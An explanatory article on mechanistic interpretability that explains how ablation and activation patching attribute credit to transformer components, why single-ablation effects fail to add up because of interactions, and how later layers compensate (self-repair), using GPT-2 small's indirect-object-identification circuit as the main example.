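# Dividing credit among interacting components of a neural network

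## What does it mean to credit a component with part of a model's behaviour?

Credit attribution is the attempt to say how much each internal part of a trained neural network contributes to something the network does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. They usually do this by ablation, which means disabling one part, running the network again and recording how much worse it performs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as mapping a network's structure and attributing responsibility among its components, and they note the parallel with methods in neuroscience. Networks are far easier to study than brains because researchers have all the weights, can read every intermediate value and can repeat an intervention as often as they like, but it is still hard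 to decide what the measured drops in performance mean.

### Components and the residual stream

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Much of the evidence on credit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers label its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

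None of these parts overwrites what came before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a residual stream: at each position in the text there is one vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. The heads within a layer also add up, each making its own separate contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, accordingly count as a component anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a whole layer, a head, an MLP or a single neuron. For any one such division, with $C_i$ for the output of component $i$ and the token's initial vector counted among them, the final state of the stream is

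$$r = \sum_i C_i .$$

The model then rescales $r$ to a standard size (the normalisation step) and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

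Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers often track the logit difference instead, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At a logit difference of 3.56, the right answer is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

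If one holds the rescaling factor $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run, every step after the residual stream is linear, and the logit of a token splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit} = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot C_i}{\sigma} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is the token's row of the final matrix, with the fixed weights of the normalisation folded in. Here credit divides cleanly, because the terms really do sum to the logit. The trouble lies in where the $C_i$ come from. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that earlier components have already filled, and it does so nonlinearly. The factor $\sigma$, for its part, depends on all the components at once. Change one term and others may change with it.

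### One sentence and the heads that complete it

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

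A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues attribute this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Group | Heads | Job on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
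| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
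| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

The evidence is uneven across the groups, but it is good for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues fed a name directly through each of these heads' weights, the name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers were unexpected. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads limit the model's loss when it makes a mistake, but they say this is speculation. They found the backups after knocking out all three name movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They list eight because they set a cut-off at a 2% effect, which they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave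 much like name movers. Later work still treats the division as settled. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, call the three name movers primary and the eight others their documented backups.

### Three ways to remove a head

Suppose a researcher wants to know what head 9.9 contributes at the final "to". Normally, the head adds a vector to the residual stream at that position. An ablation replaces this vector with another and runs the rest of the model, and the result depends on the replacement used.

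Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zero. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can disturb computations unrelated to Mary. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and averaged within each template. The average preserves what these prompts have in common, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name, but not which name it is. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts instead would have preserved the fact of the repetition, which the circuit depends on.

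Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a single other prompt, such as the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie. The model produces this vector on some input, which is not generally true of an average or of zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this as the main argument for the method. However, the effect varies with the choice of prompt, so much that McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

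An ablation effect is therefore always relative to whatever replaces the component's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, observe that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant. Head 9.9 might contribute a good deal to the model's English grammar, but it would get no credit for this with the three-name prompts as reference.

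### Patching in two directions

Activation patching generalises resample ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The experimenter measures how far this moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the patching for every component of interest. The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. This pair reveals components that handle the landmark, while pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would reveal components that track the language.

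The patch can go in either direction between a clean prompt that shows the behaviour (the Mary and John prompt) and a corrupted one that does not (the Alice, Bob and Charlie prompt). Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts head 9.9's output from the corrupted prompt, which is the same as resample ablation. If the logit difference falls, the head's clean output was necessary to keep the behaviour at full strength. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the head's output from the clean prompt. If the logit of "Mary" rises relative to that of "John", the head's clean output was sufficient to restore some of the behaviour.

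Noising and denoising give very different figures for head 9.9. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over the same 1,000 prompt pairs, noising the head reduced the logit difference by 0.294, while denoising it restored 2.575, almost nine times as much. Part of the reason is that a component's clean output already includes the effects of every clean component before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out about denoising in general. Head 9.9 attends to "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads steered it there, so patching its clean output into the corrupted run also brings in their effects.

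The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the prompt, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.919. When they used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509. Most current work uses noising, so most published importance scores measure how much worse the model does without a component when the rest of the model is working normally.

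### Direct and total effect

After a patch, the researcher still has to decide which consequences count. The total effect is the whole change in the output when later components recompute on the altered stream. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the values they had in the intact model, so that only what the patched component writes straight to the output can matter. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, with $Y$ for the output, $z'$ for the new value of component $Z$ and $m$ for the intact values of everything else,

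$$\text{TE} = Y(Z = z') - Y, \qquad \text{DE} = Y(Z = z',\, M = m) - Y .$$

When $\sigma$ also stays fixed, the direct effect of zeroing a component is the negative of its term in the sum for the logit. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

The name movers have a large direct effect because they copy "Mary" into the output. Duplicate token head 3.0 has zero direct effect on the answer. It writes at the second "John", but the model takes its prediction from the stream at "to", and only attention carries information between positions. Ranking heads by direct effect therefore leaves head 3.0 out of the explanation, although the later heads depend on the signal it helps to supply. The S-inhibition heads do write at "to", but they work mainly through other heads. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the input that the name movers receive from all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers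 attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate such routes by altering a head's output only along chosen paths. Their "direct" paths run through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other heads. McGrath and colleagues use a stricter definition and freeze the MLPs too, so figures from the two are not interchangeable.

A component's total effect is often smaller than its direct effect, even though removing the component also harms whatever depends on it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components make up the other 0.3, a behaviour the paper calls self-repair.

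### Circuits, and a sum that people take for granted

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. They commonly test this claim by measuring faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues express it as the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the intact model's. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the attention heads outside their circuit and left the MLPs alone, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

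That figure depends on the test as much as on the circuit. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the heads outside the same circuit with resampled values at all token positions, the shortfall was 1.44. Miller and colleagues list six choices in designing such a test, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way. Faithfulness can also fail to reflect a component's role. When Wang and colleagues dropped the backup and negative name movers from the circuit, it scored about as well as before.

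Still, faithfulness measures a set of components together. The more questionable habit is to measure them singly and then reason about the set. It assumes that a component's importance is one number, which an experimenter can find by removing that component from an otherwise intact model, and that such numbers add. With $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the model and $K$ for any group of components, the assumption is

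$$F(M) - F(M \setminus K) \approx \sum_{i \in K} \big[ F(M) - F(M \setminus \{i\}) \big] .$$

Few researchers would defend this as a general law, and Wang and colleagues had already found an exception. GPT-2 small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP beyond the first layer, but failed when they knocked out all of those at once. Much practice still relies on the assumption, however. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method that starts at the output and works backwards, patching one node or connection at a time and comparing the output before and after. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, nearly every study in the field uses single-component scores to choose or ablate whole sets. Software encourages the same reading. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing reward models (models that score answers by how much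 people would prefer them), divides each component's patching effect by the size of the original preference. A score of 1.0 means that patching the component removes the preference entirely, but three components could each score 1.0.

Engineers who shrink a model by deleting its lowest-scoring components assume that if removing each component alone does little damage, removing them all together will too. A claim that some mechanism explains, say, 30% of the loss also assumes that separate effects add up, when the figure comes from ablating the mechanism and dividing the damage by a reference gap. The 30% is a share of the total only if the other mechanisms, measured in the same way, account for the remaining 70%.

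## Why do the effects of single ablations not add up to the joint effect?

Suppose a model has two components that can do the same job, a primary P and a backup B. The behaviour scores 10 points with both active, 10 with P alone, 8 with B alone and 0 with neither. Removing only P lowers the score by 2 points, because B then does the job almost as well. Removing only B doesn't change the score. If these effects added up, removing both would lower the score by 2 points, but it lowers it by 10.

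The interaction between P and B is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out. With $\Delta(K)$ for the drop in score when an experimenter removes the components in $K$,

$$I_{PB} = \Delta(\{P,B\}) - \Delta(\{P\}) - \Delta(\{B\}) = 10 - 2 - 0 = 8 .$$

The effect of removing either component grows by the same 8 points once the other is gone. Removing B lowers performance by 0 points while P is active and by 8 once P is gone. Removing P lowers it by 2 points while B is active and by 10 once B is gone. An experimenter who always starts from the intact model measures only the 0 and the 2.

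Suppose the behaviour needs both components, as it would if one head found a name and another copied it to the output. The score is 10 with both active and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score by 10, and so does removing both, because the score is already 0 after the first removal. The single effects add up to 20, but the joint effect is only 10, so the interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

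Both arrangements occur within the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They measured the average logit of the correct endings minus that of the others. Ablating MLP 1 (the second, counting from zero) lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the single effects, an interaction of +0.216. MLP 0 had negative interactions, between −0.286 and −0.391, with each of the next three MLPs, so adding up the single effects would overestimate the joint effect for those pairs. The later MLPs depend on MLP 0's output, so ablating them does less additional damage once MLP 0 is gone.

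### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda compare components that the behaviour needs together to the inputs of an AND gate, and components that can each produce it alone to the inputs of an OR gate. Whether a patching experiment finds them depends on the direction of the patch. Noising either input of an AND gate breaks the behaviour, but denoising one input does not restore it while the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, noising one input leaves the behaviour intact while the other is clean, and denoising either one restores it.

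In the toy models, with "removed" as the corrupted state, the figures are these:

| Toy model | Noising each alone | Sum | Denoising each alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P with backup B | 2 and 0 | 2 | 10 and 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Both needed | 10 and 10 | 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 10 |

None of the four sums is right, though the two in each row average to 10, which is the idea behind the Shapley value.

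Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the other word is still random, so the neuron doesn't respond.

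Real components are rarely such clean gates. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a backup tends to restore only part of what the primary contributed, so ablating the primary usually still has some visible effect, like P's 2 points. The backup B, however, scores zero in every noising experiment on the intact model, just as a component with no role would.

### Interactions that come from the measure

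Components can also interact in the score without affecting each other at all. Take a choice between two answers in which two components each add 2 to the logit difference and nothing else matters. With a logit difference of $g$, the loss is

$$L(g) = \log(1 + e^{-g}) .$$

The loss is 0.018 with both components active ($g = 4$), 0.127 with one ($g = 2$) and 0.693 with neither ($g = 0$). Removing either component alone raises the loss by about 0.109, while removing both raises it by 0.675, about three times the sum of the single effects. Measured in logits, the single effects are 2 and 2 and the joint effect is 4, so there is no interaction.

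Neither component changes its output when the other is removed, but a researcher who looked only at the loss might conclude that they compensate for each other. This apparent interaction comes from the shape of the loss curve, which is nearly flat when the model is confident in the correct answer. Losing the first 2 points of logit difference therefore raises the loss a little, and losing the next 2 raises it much more. Because the curve is convex, any two components that both add to the logit difference show a positive interaction in the loss, however independent they are. The size of the interaction depends on the starting point. If something else in the model lowered the logit difference by 10, removing either component would raise the loss by 1.998 and removing both would raise it by 3.998, which is almost exactly additive.

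Probability is even harder to interpret, because it is an S-shaped function of the logit difference. Starting from a logit difference of 4, removing one of the two components lowers the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48, which looks like backup. If something else has already lowered the logit difference to 0, removing one component lowers the probability by 38 points and removing both again lowers it by 48, which looks like an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

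Counting changed answers is an even cruder measure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that take both images and text, in cases where the picture contradicts what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, the study identified 21 heads that promote the learned answer. Ablating all 21 changed the model's answer on some examples, and on 85.5% of those examples, ablating any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head alone produced 60.3% of the group's effect. The study treats these percentages as a measure of compensation and redundancy. But it also found that single ablations shrank the learned answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. Many small contributions that simply add up would give the same result if none were large enough to change the answer alone. The percentages can't distinguish that from real compensation, in which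 the remaining heads change what they do.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring effects in logits, which removes the interactions that the softmax and the logarithm introduce. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so it naturally contributes a fixed amount of logit difference, and in their experience most patching effects add up on that scale. One exception is a component whose output depends on how large the logit difference already is. Logits also don't remove the interactions that arise earlier, when attention heads and MLPs recompute on an altered stream or share a normalisation factor. The interactions between GPT-2's early MLPs were measured in logits, so they did not come from the softmax or the logarithm.

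### One term for every subset

With more than two components, correcting for pairwise interactions isn't always enough. Suppose a network scores the full 10 points as long as any one of three components remains. Removing one or two doesn't change the score, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the score by 10, so an exact account of the joint effect needs a term for the three together.

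The general recipe is the Möbius transform, which Gong and colleagues apply to ablation effects. For each group $T$ of components it defines an interaction $I_T$, and the joint effect of removing a set $K$ is the sum of the interactions of every group inside it:

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,\Delta(A), \qquad \Delta(K) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq K} I_T .$$

For a single component $I_T$ is just its own ablation effect, and for a pair it is the interaction already defined. For three components it is

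$$I_{123} = \Delta_{123} - \Delta_{12} - \Delta_{13} - \Delta_{23} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 ,$$

or whatever part of the joint effect remains after the single effects and the pairs have had their share. When any one of three components is enough, this term is 10 and all the others are zero. When the behaviour needs all three, the single effects are 10 each, the pairs −10 each and the triple +10, which again gives 30 − 30 + 10 = 10. A positive term for a pair suggests backup, but a positive term for a triple can come from either arrangement.

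The number of terms grows exponentially, with $2^n - 1$ terms for a set of $n$ components. The three name movers and eight backups in the IOI circuit have 2,047 terms: 11 single effects, 55 pairs and 1,981 terms involving three or more heads. The full 26-head circuit has about 67 million. A researcher could measure all 10,296 pairs among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not all of the roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ terms.

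Kang (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, shows that the calculation becomes feasible if most of the terms are zero and the rest involve few variables. With $K$ nonzero terms of at most $t$ variables each, the number of measurements grows only as $Kt \log n$. Kang reports that many real-world functions meet these conditions, but the variables are a function's inputs rather than the parts of a network. Redundancy is awkward for any such method because, if any one of ten components could sustain a behaviour, the only nonzero term would be the one involving all ten.

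A cheaper option is to treat whole groups as single components. Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, on prompts where the intact logit difference was 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the single effects add up to nearly the joint effect, but for all eleven heads they add up to only about half of it. If we treat the name movers as one component and the backups as another, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is larger than the two groups' separate effects combined. Gong and colleagues found that the effects were roughly additive for a random set of the same size. Adding up single effects may therefore be accurate for most sets of heads but far off for a set that contains both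 a mechanism and its replacement.

The transform can also start with nothing active and record what each component adds, as in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023). For a pair, the interaction is then the score with both active, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. In the toy model, P adds 10, B adds 8 and the pair's interaction is 10 − 10 − 8 + 0 = −8. The scores are the same as before, but backup now gives a negative interaction, whereas measuring the drop in score from removing components gave a positive one.

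### What a single patching score already contains

Even a score for one component contains an interaction, because the component interacts with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this by comparing four runs. Let $Y(r, h)$ be the output measure when a component's output is $h$ and everything that bypasses it carries $r$, with 1 for clean values and 0 for corrupted ones. The bypass consists of the residual stream arriving from earlier layers and, for an attention head, the other heads in its layer. Later layers recompute as usual. Then

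$$\begin{aligned}
\text{denoising: PIE} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0), \\
\text{noising: NIE} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0), \\
\text{INT} &= Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0) .
\end{aligned}$$

The names come from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how effects pass through intermediate variables. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the effect of the component's clean output when the bypass is corrupted. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of the same output when the bypass is clean. The two differ by an interaction term: NIE = PIE + INT. Noising measures NIE, so its result includes both the component's own effect and its interaction with the rest of the model's computation in that run.

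Head 9.9, a name mover, has a denoising score of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which add up to a noising score of 0.294. For head 5.5, an induction head, the interaction is positive, and the sum is 0.020 + 1.062 = 1.082. Denoising ranks 9.9 first among the 144 heads and 5.5 nineteenth, while noising ranks 5.5 second and 9.9 twelfth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against discarding the interaction, because a ranking by PIE would lose most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Those heads contribute only when the prompt has a repeated name to detect and later heads can use the result.

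INT has the opposite sign to the interaction $I$ used for pairs of removed components. In the toy model, noising P gives 2 and denoising it gives 10, so INT is −8, while $I_{PB}$ is +8. The signs differ because INT compares the joint contribution of P and the rest with their separate contributions, whereas $I$ compares the effect of removing components together with the effects of removing each alone. A negative INT therefore indicates backup, and a positive INT indicates components that need each other. However, the same paper's cross-interactions between components, written xINT, have the same sign as $I$. INT also doesn't identify the other components involved. Some of the IOI backups have a negative INT but hardly interact with the name movers.

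The terminology varies as well as the signs. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected parts of the MLPs in medical language models, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy but cautions that it is a single unreplicated measurement. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses "redundancy" in the same way for a small transformer that analyses jets, which are sprays of particles produced in collisions. Removing one pair of its heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, although their separate effects added up to 2.244.

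This usage is based on the overlap between the two components' damage, but damage also overlaps when a behaviour needs both components. The jet figures also don't look like backup. If the single effects add up to 2.244, at least one of them must be 1.122 or more, which is greater than the effect of removing both heads. If one head were a backup for the other, removing both would do the most damage. One possible explanation is that each head's output is useful only in combination with the other's, and misleading without it.

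### Why some experiments hide the problem

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a formula for the size of INT. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final output measure. For a smooth $\Psi$,

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar H \, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert .$$

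Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $\Psi$ curves, and $\bar H$ is its average over the region between the four runs. In a one-dimensional example, if $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the component contributes 1 and the bypass contributes 2, then the output is 9 with both, 1 with only the component, 4 with only the bypass, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals the product of the two contributions, 1 × 2, times the second derivative, 2.

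The interaction vanishes if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if $\Psi$ changes linearly between them. Otherwise the inequality gives only an upper bound, since the two changes may lie in directions along which $\Psi$ hardly curves. As a check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six IOI heads from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, with INT becoming more negative for head 9.9 and more positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6.

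The choice of prompts therefore decides how much interaction an experiment will show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison of noising and denoising rankings covers several tasks and models:

| Task | Difference in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
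| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

With a correlation of 0.996, the choice of method barely matters, but with a correlation of 0.10 the rankings have little in common. The lowest correlations come from models larger than GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers worked out the IOI circuit, so good agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement in larger models.

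Closely matched prompts keep the interaction small, but they also cause noising to miss heads whose contribution consists almost entirely of interaction. When the names are swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition have less to distinguish. Noising then ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

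Artificial test models have a similar weakness. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into network weights, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Tracr gives each of the program's variables its own separate directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. As a result, the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs in a standard collection, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. So a method that credits components one at a time can succeed on most of this collection and still give wrong results in GPT-2.

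### Removing the circuit and removing everything

When a researcher patches several components at once, interactions among the components join the interactions with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' theorem for a set $C$ of components writes the joint effect as

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{PIE}(M) + \sum_{M \in C} \text{INT}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T),$$

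where $Y(C)$ is the output with the components in $C$ corrupted. The first two sums together are the ordinary noising scores, and the third contains the Möbius terms for pairs and larger groups. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any network and can't by itself show that the third sum is large. It does make clear that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score includes every interaction among the 118 heads outside the circuit.

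The measured cross-interactions in the IOI circuit are substantial. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that detects the repeated name have a negative interaction, and the strongest is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. These fit the AND gate, because the S-inhibition heads need the information that the earlier heads supply. A positive interaction is consistent with one head backing up the other but doesn't establish it. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive interaction without backup. For example, negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 once head 8.6 is removed. Removing 8.6 does harm of its own but also halves the harm that 10.7 does, so removing 10.7 as well recovers less than it would in the intact model.

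The largest discrepancy appeared when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated every head in the model. When they used replacement values from prompts with unrelated names at all token positions, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Also ablating the other 118 heads therefore made the model better at the task, and this happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had earlier reported the same pattern when cutting connections between components, both for IOI and for the task of completing a later year.

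The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so on balance they help. But ablating them raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated, so in that case they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the whole effect of the outside heads. Measurements on the intact model alone would not reveal this interaction.

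Shares of credit become hard to interpret in such a case. Ablating the circuit alone causes 129% of the 3.68 lost when all the heads are ablated, and ablating the other heads alone causes 39%, for a total of 168%. A researcher could make the shares add up to 100% by ablating one group first and counting only the further damage from ablating the other, but the shares then depend on the order. Ablating the circuit first gives it 129% and the other heads −29%, while ablating the other heads first gives the circuit 61% and the other heads 39%.

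## How much do other components compensate after an ablation?

A positive interaction between two components means that removing one makes the other matter more. The other component's output may or may not have changed, because a curved loss function can produce the same effect without such a change. Researchers test whether a network compensates for an ablation by comparing the remaining components' outputs before and after it.

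### Measuring the repair

If nothing else in the model reacted to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly the component's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A researcher can find out what made up the other 0.7 by recording every component's direct effect in both runs, with results such as these:

| Part of the model | Intact | Head ablated | Change |
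|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| A later MLP | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.7 | 2.4 | −0.3 |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect, and then break it down by source:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\text{DE} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}} .$$

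In the example this gives −0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7, of which 0.4 comes from attention and 0.3 from the MLP. The last term accounts for the final normalisation step, which rescales every contribution when the length of the residual stream changes. McGrath and colleagues use a slightly different total, the compensatory effect, which sums the changes in the layers after the ablated one.

The attention layer and the MLP both count towards the repair. The attention layer contributes more than it did before. The MLP was lowering the logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and now lowers it by less. They illustrate the difference with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always zero. In self-repair in the narrow sense, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and equals $u$ once $x$ is removed. Removing $x$ leaves the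 output unchanged in both cases, so a researcher could not tell them apart from the output alone.

Both measures use the direct effect as the benchmark, which suits components that write the answer themselves but not those that work through others. Duplicate token head 3.0 has no direct effect on the IOI answer, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating it lowered the logit difference by 0.544. The formula would count this as self-repair of −0.544. Later heads may have made up part of the loss, but the formula gives only the net of repair and damage. Rushing and Nanda call it "downstream breakage" when a head had a positive direct effect and later components do worse without it, and they leave those cases aside.

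### Whole layers in a model recalling facts

McGrath and colleagues made the first broad measurement in 2023, on a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token and measured the change in the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

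McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also disrupts whatever depends on it. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the logit than before. The other attention layers hardly changed, while several later MLPs subtracted less from the logit. The unchanged layers may not have depended on layer 18's output, or layer 20 may have replaced both layer 18's contribution to the logit and the information that other layers used from it. The researchers point out that only experiments with several ablations at once could decide between these explanations.

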